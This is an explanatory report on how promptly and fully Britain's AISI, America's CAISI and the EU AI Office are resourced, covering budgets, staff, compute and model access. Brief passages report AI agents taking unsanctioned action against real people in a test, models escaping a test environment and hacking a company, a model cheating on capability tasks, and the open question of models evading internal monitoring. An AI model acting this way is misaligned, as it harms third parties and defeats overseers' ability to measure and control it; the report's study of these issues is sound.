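# When and how fully governments and their allies resource AI safety research

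## What AI safety work needs and who provides it

AI safety research aims to find, measure and prevent dangerous behaviour by AI systems and dangerous uses of them. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as intended. Others measure how much a model helps somebody plan a cyberattack, test the safeguards meant to prevent this, or look for ways to keep control of a system that does not quite act as intended. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, lists all of these among its research areas, along with how AI systems sway people's opinions.

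Much of the worry about AI safety concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, decide who may see them before release, and compete with universities and ministries for the people who understand them. To check such a model, an outsider needs money, computing power, skilled staff and access to the model. Governments, foundations and the companies supply some of each. How early they do so and how much of the need they cover can vary by input and by country.

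### Researchers, institutes and regulators

University groups, non-profits, government institutes and regulators all want roughly the same resources, but they stand very differently towards the companies.

Academic and non-profit researchers have the least leverage. They can study any public model, but can study an unreleased one only if its developer invites them. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on such an invitation in June. Philanthropy has paid for some of this testing, though Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls that money unpredictable and insufficient.

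A safety institute is a government body that tests frontier models and studies their risks, usually without power to compel companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has about £66 million a year. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI's October 2024 account of its methods, dates the institute's work from November 2023.

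Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024 according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. The name changed again in autumn 2026, after President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI here refers to the body under all its names. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI gets, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*.

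Both institutes need companies' consent to see unreleased models, and companies can withdraw it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the two companies might keep new models from AISI; for Anthropic, it was the second refusal within a month. The American arrangement is voluntary too. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. He also specified that this part of the order must not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. The White House finished the framework in August but had not released it when *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026)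 appeared the next month, so outsiders could not easily tell what the companies had agreed to.

Unlike an institute, a regulator can demand what it needs. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. The Commission created the office by a decision of 24 January 2024 (OECD, *EU AI Office*, 2026), some months before the Act entered into force. Marcelin (2026) notes in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that no national authority shares the office's power over these models.

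The EU AI Office was set up before it had enforcement powers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers that would take effect on 2 August 2026. From then, the office can require technical documents and summaries of training data. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can order a company to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, to withdraw the model from the market. Fines run up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

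All of this affects access but hardly affects the other inputs. The office can order a company to open up a model, but it still has to find someone able to examine it. Christoph described its unit for the riskiest models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller, so the office may have a legal right to examine a model but nobody free to test it. AISI can have a team ready to start but no access to the model.

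### One test, from contract to report

To see what each input does, suppose a team wants to test a new frontier model before its public release.

Outside testing of AI models begins with a contract. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up. CAISI prefers standing agreements, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These cover tests before and after release and allow work in classified settings.

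The team mainly wants the contract to provide model access, meaning permission and the technical means to use the model, with enough information and time to study it properly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the model, the information and the time as separate things that a company can grant or hold back. It distinguishes three levels of access to the model itself. With black-box access, a tester sends questions and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it.

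Testers need deeper access largely because of safeguards. A model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens may still contain the answer, so a tester who sees only refusals learns about the safeguard but little about the model's knowledge. AISI therefore asks for a version not trained to refuse, the ability to switch safeguards off, a way to train the model further, and regular talks with the company's engineers. OpenAI gave METR the finished model and a version METR calls "railfree", apparently one without the usual guardrails, along with the model's raw written reasoning, a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire. That is generous by recent standards, but on Charnock and colleagues' scale it still looks like black-box access with a good deal of added information.

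Testers do much of their work before the model arrives. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises them to settle why they are testing, define what they want to measure, choose tests that measure it, design the procedure and write the code. AISI goes further and approves its experiments and a draft of the report in advance, so that staff can start at once. This stage needs skilled staff and money that the team can spend as the work requires, whether on salaries, outside specialists, equipment or secure premises. One test may call for machine-learning engineers, a virologist, a penetration tester and somebody who knows statistics. By the time the model arrives, most of the period in which a grant would have been useful has passed.

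To run the tests, the team needs compute, the processing power, mostly on specialised chips, that people use to train, run and test AI models. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, can use a lot of it, and testers repeat runs to get reliable results. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported that standard tests cap how much compute an agent may use, and that raising the cap changes the capability they measure. In its earlier cyber tests, success rates were higher when agents could use more compute. A team that is short of compute will tend to underestimate how capable a model is, and perhaps how dangerous.

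The company can provide some of that compute. If the team uses the model over the internet, the model runs on the company's machines, and the company can waive the bill. This is in-kind support, which means giving compute, model credits or staff time instead of money. The team still needs its own secure machines for the tasks the agent works on. During a routine AISI cyber test in 2026, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute has since tightened its test environment and says more work is needed.

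Time is usually the resource in shortest supply. In 2024 AISI estimated that light, automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests with some manual work would take one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming, in which specialists try by hand to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model, could take several weeks. Charnock and colleagues point out that AISI and Apollo Research, another outside tester, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By AISI's estimates, that is enough time for the light tests and not much else. The shortfall may be smaller than these figures suggest, because AISI described its timetable as an ideal and its tools have probably got faster since.

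Interpreting the results also takes staff. METR estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. More compute alone would not have resolved the problem, because people had to read what the model had done and decide what counted as cheating.

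The last step is to report the findings. AISI wants to give its findings to the company before release, while problems can still be fixed. METR published its own report and says that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information, and METR told readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. METR also said that no test of this kind could establish whether a model had learned to evade the company's internal monitoring, and that an outsider would need deep access to internal systems to find out.

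In November 2026 OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to give assessors access to its systems. They may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is much more access than OpenAI offered in June, which looked ample at the time.

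### Who counts as an ally

AISI says it informs "allied governments" but does not list them. The ten members of the International Network are a reasonable guide: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. An ally in this sense is a partner in testing and research, not necessarily in defence. The list is incomplete, since Germany belongs only through the EU but issued a joint statement with Britain on advanced AI safety and security in June 2026.

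Allies also include private funders and firms that support public or independent safety work. Examples are a foundation that pays for a university's alignment research, and a company that lends chips to a public institute or gives the institute's testers access to an unreleased model. A company's spending on its own safety staff does not count as allied support, however useful the work, because outsiders cannot direct it.

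Companies are awkward allies because the same firm can be a donor, a research partner and the subject of a test, and it can withdraw its help when the test matters most. Microsoft and Google DeepMind both have research partnerships with AISI and have agreed to let CAISI test their models.

### Late for what, and partial against what

A resource is early if a team can use it before the work that needs it has to start, and late otherwise. The same resource can therefore be late for one task and early for another. An evaluator who joined the EU AI Office in September 2026 was late for the start of its enforcement powers in August but early for any model due out in 2027. The strictest test is whether the resource arrived before somebody was harmed. More practical tests are whether it arrived before the model was released or before a legal duty began.

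Provision is full if it covers what the task needs, and partial if the amount falls short or some inputs are missing. Missing inputs are easy to overlook because the inputs are poor substitutes for one another. Money can buy compute fairly quickly and staff more slowly, but it doesn't give anyone the right to see an unreleased model, so a test may be impossible to run even with a large budget.

Whether a government appears to fund AI safety research fully can depend on what its budget is compared with. Almost any public budget looks trivial next to what companies spend on building models, but the same budget may look generous next to its own size a few years earlier. Neither comparison shows whether a team could do its job. A better test is whether the budget covers the work, given the models to be tested, the depth of testing and the time available. But a government that asks very little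 of its institute will appear to fund it fully by this test, so the needs that researchers and regulators state for themselves also have to count, even though they would receive the money.

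## How to measure whether resources are late or incomplete

People who state a need usually specify an amount, and sometimes a date. Anyone can then check how long the resource took to arrive and how much of it came. Both checks involve choices that can change how prompt or generous the same government looks.

### Six dates

Provision lag is the time between when a need is stated and when a team can use the resource. For public money, it helps to record six dates: when somebody stated the need, when the government announced money, when the legislature granted it by law, when the agency spent it, when new staff started work, and when they delivered something, such as a test report. A lag measured only to the announcement will usually look short, even though the team can't use the money yet.

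The EU AI Office shows how much the choice of dates matters. On 29 May 2024 the European Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). That December Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted only about 85 staff, of whom about 30 worked specifically on implementing the AI Act, in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). In 2026 the Commission confirmed in a parliamentary reply that the office had more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

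The office reached its promised size about two years late if measured from its opening date, but roughly on time if measured from August 2026, when its enforcement powers began. Total headcount also doesn't show which posts are empty. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations complained that the office had no head of its AI safety unit more than 100 days into its set-up. The British institute, by contrast, hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier companies in under three months. The European unit got a permanent head in January 2026, some 19 months after the office opened, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

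The same choice of endpoint arises with outside testers. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported that the AI Office planned a €9.08 million tender for contractors to help it assess general-purpose models. A group led by the consulting firm Capgemini is now responsible for developing cyber tests and running them on demand, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The lag could be measured to the date the office chose the group, but the group still has to build its tests, so measuring to the first finished test will give a longer lag.

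In the American case, the measured lag depends most on the starting date. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI much of its present work. The administration later asked Congress for $27 million for the centre in fiscal year 2027, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. That fiscal year began in October 2026, so the lag between assigning the work and funding it is at least 14 months, and longer if Congress did not grant the money on the first day. The lag is about half a year if measured from the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, but that understates the delay, because officials prepared the request before either model came out. The Institute for Progress also describes more than a year of warnings that models would soon be this good at cyberattacks, and the lag from the first of those warnings is well over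 a year and a half.

Which of these dates to use depends on the purpose, but comparisons between countries must at least use the same pair of stages. Otherwise, a government that announces early will appear faster than one that hires early.

### The coverage ratio

The coverage ratio is the resource provided divided by the resource needed. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre, "CAISI+", with an annual operating budget of $67 million to $155 million. CAISI's $10 million a year covers about 6 to 15 percent of that budget.

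That leaves out set-up costs, which the Federation of American Scientists puts at another $155 million to $275 million. If the government had to pay all of that in the first year, coverage for the year would fall to between 2 and 5 percent. But the funding figure could be higher. CAISI has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. The Institute for Progress counts half of the loan towards 2026, bringing the year's funding to $15 million, which would raise coverage to between 10 and 22 percent before set-up costs.

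For the EU, the obvious unit is staff. The team overseeing the riskiest models had 36 people just before its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a European think tank, recommends at least 160 by 2030. The current team is 22.5 percent of that number, but this compares today's staff with a need four years away. If the need grows by 20 percent a year until 2030, about 77 people are needed in 2026, and the team has 47 percent of them, which is still low but about twice the first figure.

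Even the figure of 36 staff is uncertain. tportal, citing Politico, gave 37, and the Commission's reply put the safety unit at over 40. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 were new and joined the same team, coverage of the 2030 target would rise to 46 percent. But 38 is close to the size of the existing team, so the report may have described existing staff as recruits. Two months later the New York Times still counted only about 40 people in the unit, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. It would be a bigger mistake to compare the target of 160 with all 140 staff of the AI Office, which would put coverage at 88 percent even though most of them do other work.

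### A need that grows

A budget can be right when a government sets it and far too small soon afterwards. Suppose the need grows 2.5-fold a year and the budget stays flat. A budget that covers everything today will cover 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40 percent, after one year, and 1 ÷ 2.5², or 16 percent, after two. More generally:

coverage after *t* years = coverage today × (yearly budget growth ÷ yearly need growth)^*t*

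Under this assumption, CAISI's requested increase from $10 million to $27 million, a factor of 2.7, would slightly more than keep pace for one year. From a baseline of $15 million, the increase is a factor of 1.8, and coverage would shrink by more than a quarter despite the larger budget.

The formula also implies that a delay can leave funding incomplete even if nobody cuts the budget. If officials work out exactly what a centre needs and the money arrives 14 months later, it will cover only about a third of the need by then.

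The growth rate of 2.5 is only an illustration, and the real rate may be lower. The Institute for Progress expects that many tests, once built, can run for years before they need major updates, which would free engineers for other work. But a model's performance increasingly depends on the software around it, and testers have to experiment to find its best set-up. They also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem or got through by brute force. Longer tasks usually produce more to read, and the number of models worth testing may also grow.

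### The scarcest input

Money, staff, compute and access each have a coverage ratio of their own, and it is tempting to average them. But a team can do no more than its scarcest input allows:

share of the work possible = the lowest of the four coverage ratios

A unit might have all the money, 80 percent of the model access, half the compute and a quarter of the staff it needs. The average is 64 percent, but the unit can do only a quarter of its work. Borrowing enough chips from a company to double its compute would not change that, but doubling its staff would let it do half.

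After the release of Mythos, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends the country's critical infrastructure, went weeks without access to the model, according to the Institute for Progress. Access was the resource the agency lacked most, and the Federation of American Scientists warns of a similar problem with compute. Some tests require a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and a government centre that holds them becomes a target for foreign spies. The cluster could be small, perhaps 128 to 512 chips, but it would need security that no existing data centre has. Without that security, the enlarged centre could receive its full $155 million a year and still be unable to host a company's model safely.

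The rule is too strict over longer periods, because people find substitutes. The EU is using contractors to make up for some of the specialists it lacks, and CAISI could share the design of biological or nuclear tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. But a substitute for one input often uses up some of another. Contractors, for example, need access, and somebody has to brief them and check their work.

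### Where the benchmarks come from

A coverage ratio is only as good as the number underneath the line, and the published estimates of need differ a great deal.

The Federation of American Scientists estimated the budget for a proposed centre with 80 to 150 technical staff that would test models, run safety research and warn the President directly in an emergency. The yearly budget is roughly $840,000 to $1 million per technical employee, so a large part of it presumably pays for security, computers and other staff. The 6 to 15 percent figure compares CAISI's funding with the budget of this much more ambitious centre, so it doesn't mean that CAISI can do only 6 to 15 percent of its present job.

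The Institute for Progress estimate, published in May 2026, is easier to check. Its analysts listed the tasks that the administration had already given CAISI, spoke to members of leading testing organisations and compared their staffing figures with those of bodies like AISI. They multiplied a salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to cover other employment costs, giving about $350,000 per person. The four main areas of work come to $52 million, enough for roughly 150 people at that rate. Leadership, support staff, overheads, contracts and compute bring the total to $84 million. A "limited" version, which would run basic tests but skip many secondary tasks, would cost $26 million.

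Compute is the weak part of the estimate. The analysts set it at 8 percent of staff and overhead costs, which implies less than $6 million a year, instead of calculating it from the number and length of the tests. That may be too little if CAISI has to run agents on long tasks many times. The $84 million figure is also presented inconsistently. The appendix gives it as the most the centre would cost, while the summary gives it as the least the centre would need, and the Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* repeats it as a minimum.

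The table compares each estimate with three possible budgets: the $10 million appropriation, the $15 million that includes the loan, and the $27 million request.

| Estimate of yearly need | $10m covers | $15m covers | $27m would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $26m: Institute for Progress, limited centre | 38% | 58% | 104% |
| $67m: Federation of American Scientists, low end | 15% | 22% | 40% |
| $84m: Institute for Progress, equipped centre | 12% | 18% | 32% |
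| $155m: Federation of American Scientists, high end | 6% | 10% | 17% |

The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its centre, CAISI, if it gave it the same share of government spending as Britain gives AISI. CAISI's $10 million is about 1 percent of that. The result depends heavily on what counts as government spending. With rough totals of £1.3 trillion for all British public spending and $7 trillion for the American federal government, AISI's £66 million scales up to only about $350 million. A share of spending also measures priority more than need. Testing a given model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, so a government with five times the budget doesn't need five times as many testers.

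Pour Demain arrived at 160 by comparing the AI Office's projected staff and budget with the enforcement work ahead of it. Eight safety think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached the figure independently, but a shared source seems more likely.

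Comparisons between the AI Office and other public bodies are hard to interpret when the bodies do different jobs. Voss compared the 30 people implementing the AI Act in late 2024 with the more than 150 at the British institute (AISI), and wanted the EU to have more than 200 the following year. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that AISI began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. But of the two, only the AI Office has a law to enforce. The Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does a more similar job. Christoph notes that it had a larger staff and experience from competition cases. It opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023. None of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, so an AI Office that has fined nobody by August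 2027 would be no slower.

Some researchers set the target as a share of AI spending. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. Unlike a fixed sum, this target rises automatically with spending on more capable models. But it isn't based on a list of tasks, and nobody knows whether the field could spend the money well. Economists use the term absorptive capacity for how much new money an organisation or field can use well within a given time. The target also gives companies a reason to relabel more of their ordinary product testing as "safety" to get closer to a third.

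The one-third rule would require about $333 million of safety spending for every $1 billion of AI research. AISI and CAISI together have about $100 million a year. That is a very low floor for worldwide safety spending, because it leaves out other governments, foundations and everything companies spend on their own models. The companies' share is the hardest to estimate, because they don't report safety spending under a common definition and one engineer's work may make a model both safer and more useful. Any worldwide total therefore depends heavily on whether it includes company staff, work on privacy and bias, or routine checks before a release. Bengio and colleagues counted papers instead, and estimated that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are on safety. That is well below a third, but papers are a poor proxy for money because companies publish only some of their work.

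### Advocates' numbers, and results

Most of these estimates come from people who want governments to spend more. The Federation of American Scientists memo was written in a fellowship for people who want to turn policy ideas into practice. The testers who advised the Institute for Progress work in a field that would gain from a larger CAISI. Their arithmetic may still be right, but an advocate who could defend either $60 million or $90 million has a reason to choose the higher figure.

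One check is whether people with different interests also think resources are short. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also describes CAISI as not appropriately funded. Veterans of the first Trump administration founded the institute, and its paper attacks Biden-era diversity policies, so it is not an obvious ally of the safety movement. The paper supports the claim that CAISI has too little money, but it doesn't establish the size of the shortfall. The administration's own request for $27 million is better evidence because it gives a specific amount and comes from the people who would have to defend the spending. That amount is close to the $26 million "limited" estimate and far below the others.

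The European Commission estimated that it would need 53 more full-time staff for a new role supervising certain AI systems, according to a document from the Council of the European Union. Officials asking for posts also have an interest in the number, and the role is separate from overseeing the models themselves. But 53 people for one added duty is more than the 36 then overseeing the riskiest models, which makes 160 for that job look less excessive.

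The lowest estimate gives the most cautious measure of the shortfall. CAISI's $15 million covers 58 percent of the $26 million that a basic version of its job would cost, leaving it $11 million short each year. With higher estimates, the shortfall could be as much as $140 million a year.

The other objection is that spending does not measure results. The Federation of American Scientists offers good evidence for this in its case for a bigger CAISI, which credits the centre with consistently rigorous tests despite its small budget. A low coverage ratio is better evidence of how many models a team can test, and how deeply, than of the quality of each test. Judging results directly would require knowing what share of new frontier models an institute tested before release, how long each report took, and whether the company changed anything afterwards.

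More staff can also fail to help when the obstacle is legal rather than financial. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Uuk, citing the New York Times, writes that it was unclear whether the AI Office could act, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The office would have had the same legal problem even with 160 people in place.

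## How public money reaches the safety institutes

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became Britain's safety institute, AISI, seven months later. An American administration has less freedom to start a body this way, because Congress decides how much each agency may spend and often on what. This is only part of the reason AISI's budget is several times that of its American counterpart, CAISI, since Congress could have granted CAISI more in any year since its founding.

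### Britain's £100 million

Ministers at first wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, as well as to make them safe. It turned to the risks of frontier models after Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge in June 2023, so counting the whole £100 million as safety money from the first day slightly overstates the safety funding.

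The money came before any AI disaster, including the kind that most worries AISI, such as a biological weapon built with a model's help. But it came too late for the taskforce to test ChatGPT or GPT-4 before OpenAI released them in November 2022 and March 2023. The first public results came in May 2024, when, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, the institute published tests of five models that anyone could already use. Basic tricks got past the safeguards of all five, and several models had a knowledge of chemistry and biology comparable to that of somebody with a PhD. Thirteen months from an announcement to published results is still quick for a government, and the EU AI Office took longer than that to find a permanent head for its safety unit.

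Announcing funding doesn't release the money. In Britain the Treasury sets each department's spending limit, usually for several years at once in a Spending Review, and the department divides the money among its programmes. Parliament then votes on each department's total once a year. The House of Commons has not refused one of these requests for about a century, so money agreed by the Treasury is almost certain to arrive. Parliament also approves an advance, usually 45 percent of the current year's amount, to fund departments from the start of the financial year in April until the main vote in the summer.

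AISI's money comes out of its department's total, so Parliament does not vote on it separately. Ministers can therefore fund AISI quickly, but they could also cut it quickly, and few members of Parliament would notice a change of £20 million in a department that spends billions.

When AISI opened in November 2023, the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. The 2025 Spending Review set departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028–29, which lets AISI hire staff and sign contracts without waiting for a new settlement each year. AISI's budget was about £66 million a year until October 2026, when ministers announced another £120 million. At £66 million a year, the original £100 million would have lasted about 18 months.

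The drawback of a long funding settlement is that it can fall short as an institute's needs grow. In 2023 ministers could hardly have known what it would cost to test an AI agent on tasks that take a skilled person a whole day.

Researchers outside government had to wait for a separate scheme. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, announced £8.5 million in grants for "systemic AI safety", which covers work on protecting society from risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. AISI opened the scheme in October, after a general election had brought in a new government, with an initial £4 million, 47 percent of the total. It expected to fund about 20 projects with up to £200,000 each. Applicants had until 26 November to apply and were due to hear by the end of January. Successful applicants would get their awards in February 2025.

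If everything ran on time, the process took nine months from announcement to grant, and almost five of those passed before anyone could apply. The wait probably mattered little for a study of how hospitals should adopt AI, but it could make a test of one particular model pointless, since the developer might have replaced the model by the time the grant arrived. AISI has since set up a larger grant scheme, the Alignment Project, with outside partners.

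### How a dollar gets through Congress

CAISI's money starts as a line in NIST's budget request to the Commerce Department. The department sends its own request to the White House budget office, and the President sends Congress a budget for the whole government. House and Senate committees each write spending bills, the two chambers agree on one text, and the President signs it. Only this final text is an appropriation, a grant of money that an agency may spend. NIST then draws up a spending plan and obligates the money, which means committing it by hiring people, buying equipment or signing contracts.

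NIST works on several of these cycles at once. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented on 16 June, includes a timeline that shows work on the budgets for 2026, 2027 and 2028. The 2028 fiscal year runs from October 2027 to September 2028, so the officials drafting that request had to guess what they would need to test the models that exist a year or two later.

The later steps can take months, as they did for the 2026 budget. The administration had asked for a $325 million cut to NIST, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, and a House panel proposed an increase of nearly $123 million instead. The fiscal year began on 1 October 2025 with no spending act and a record-breaking government shutdown. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the committees released a compromise on 5 January 2026, the House passed it by 397 to 28 on 8 January,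 and the Senate passed it by 82 to 15 a week later. President Trump signed it on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year (James, 2026, *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*).

Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million on expanding that work through CAISI. NIST could therefore have given CAISI $6 million without breaking the instruction, but it would presumably have needed the committees' permission to give it $15 million. News reports usually leave out the "up to" and say that CAISI received $10 million.

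Agencies also had 45 days after the signing, until about 9 March, to submit their spending plans. Gates and Szakal's timeline lists the 2026 plan as "under Executive Branch review". If the plan was still under review when they presented the timeline in June, NIST was more than three months past the deadline, with about three and a half months of the fiscal year left. But the timeline may only show when the review took place.

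Some of the money then stays unspent. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows a 2025 appropriation of $51.0 million for AI work, of which the agency obligated $38.2 million, or 75 percent. For 2026 it planned to obligate $70.0 million, $14 million more than that year's appropriation, so most of the remainder seems to have carried over. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so they don't show how much CAISI left unspent, but they do show that even an appropriation can overstate what reaches researchers in a given year.

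### Three years at $10 million

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute, now called CAISI, in November 2023, the same week Britain opened its own. CAISI got $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress didn't pass a regular spending bill for the Commerce Department for fiscal 2025, so it extended the previous year's funding for the whole year. It passed one for fiscal 2026 and kept CAISI's funding at $10 million.

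The loan from the Technology Modernization Fund added to this. NIST's accounts show that the General Services Administration, which runs the fund, transferred $4.3 million to it in 2025, probably as part of the loan.

The 2027 request was the first serious attempt to raise CAISI's budget. NIST asked to add $16.053 million to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. Two months later, Gates and Szakal's slides showed the centre's budget rising from $11 million to $28 million. The extra million looks like an inflation adjustment counted twice. NIST's request for all its AI work rises by $17 million, of which $0.947 million is for inflation and $16.053 million is for CAISI. The slides appear to add the whole $17 million to the $11 million base, which already includes the adjustment, since $10 million plus $0.947 million plus $16.053 million comes to exactly $27 million. The House Science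 Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a July hearing, also uses $27 million, which is the safer figure.

NIST would spend about $11 million of the increase on rapid tests of American and foreign models, and about $5 million on research and published evaluations. It would create 34 posts, but because these take time to fill, the budget assumes a quarter of first-year salaries will go unspent, leaving the equivalent of 25 full-time staff. Pay and benefits would cost about $5.1 million, roughly a third of the increase. Another $3 million would go to research contracts and $1.8 million to equipment.

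Unusually, NIST also states in the request what the money should produce, which gives Congress something to check. It expects to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it, rising to twelve and five from 2029. In the first year, that works out at $4 million for each additional report. This figure is crude because CAISI's new staff would also do work that is never made public, including tests in classified settings.

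CAISI's increase is the only one in NIST's request. The administration wanted to cut the agency's budget by 53.8 percent, from $1,847 million to $854 million. The 2026 total included $663 million for one-off projects that members of Congress had chosen, and without those projects the cut is about 28 percent. The request would still take $19 million from biotechnology and $28 million from quantum science. CAISI needs biologists to test whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen, and the biotechnology cut may leave fewer of them at NIST.

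### The 2027 bills and the freeze

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) sent its 2027 bill to the full House on 15 May. The bill provides $725.4 million for NIST's laboratory programmes, which include CAISI. That is $119 million below the 2026 level, as the House Appropriations Committee Democrats point out, and $3.8 million below the administration's request. The committee kept a $175 million manufacturing programme that the administration wanted to close, and added $274.6 million for projects in members' districts. To give CAISI its full increase out of the laboratory money, NIST would have to make all the cuts the administration proposed and cut another $3.8 million.

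The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The draft recommends $81.1 billion for all the departments and agencies in the bill, against $77.3 billion in the House version, so it leaves more room for NIST funding. The *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields the committee wants to support at NIST and two other agencies, but this general support doesn't commit anyone to an amount for CAISI.

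Neither bill is law. Congress has to pass twelve regular spending bills each year, and as of 30 November the House had passed three and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The government has been running on a stopgap budget, called a continuing resolution. The House passed it by 370 to 48 (Edwards, 2026, *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*), and President Trump signed it on 2 September. It prevented a shutdown in October but lasts only until 11 December.

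Rosenberg (2026) explains in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* that, by default, a stopgap keeps most funding at existing levels and leaves out money for new programmes. An agency can't get around this by spending quickly at the start of the year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026* (2025), the stopgap that ended the previous autumn's shutdown, barred agencies from paying out unusually large shares of a programme's money early on and restricted new grants from such programmes.

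Under the freeze, CAISI would get about $2 million for the ten weeks to 11 December, if its $10 million is spread evenly over the year. The freeze will probably last longer. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office is preparing for a stopgap that runs until 31 March 2027, and on 5 December Representative Joe Courtney predicted much the same in Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. By the end of March, CAISI would have received about $5 million, compared with $13.5 million at the requested rate.

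If Congress then granted the full $27 million, CAISI would have six months to spend the remaining $22 million, at more than four times its spending rate in the first half of the year. If new posts take three months to fill on average, as NIST's budget implies, a typical recruit would start around the end of June 2027, almost two years after the AI Action Plan gave CAISI the work.

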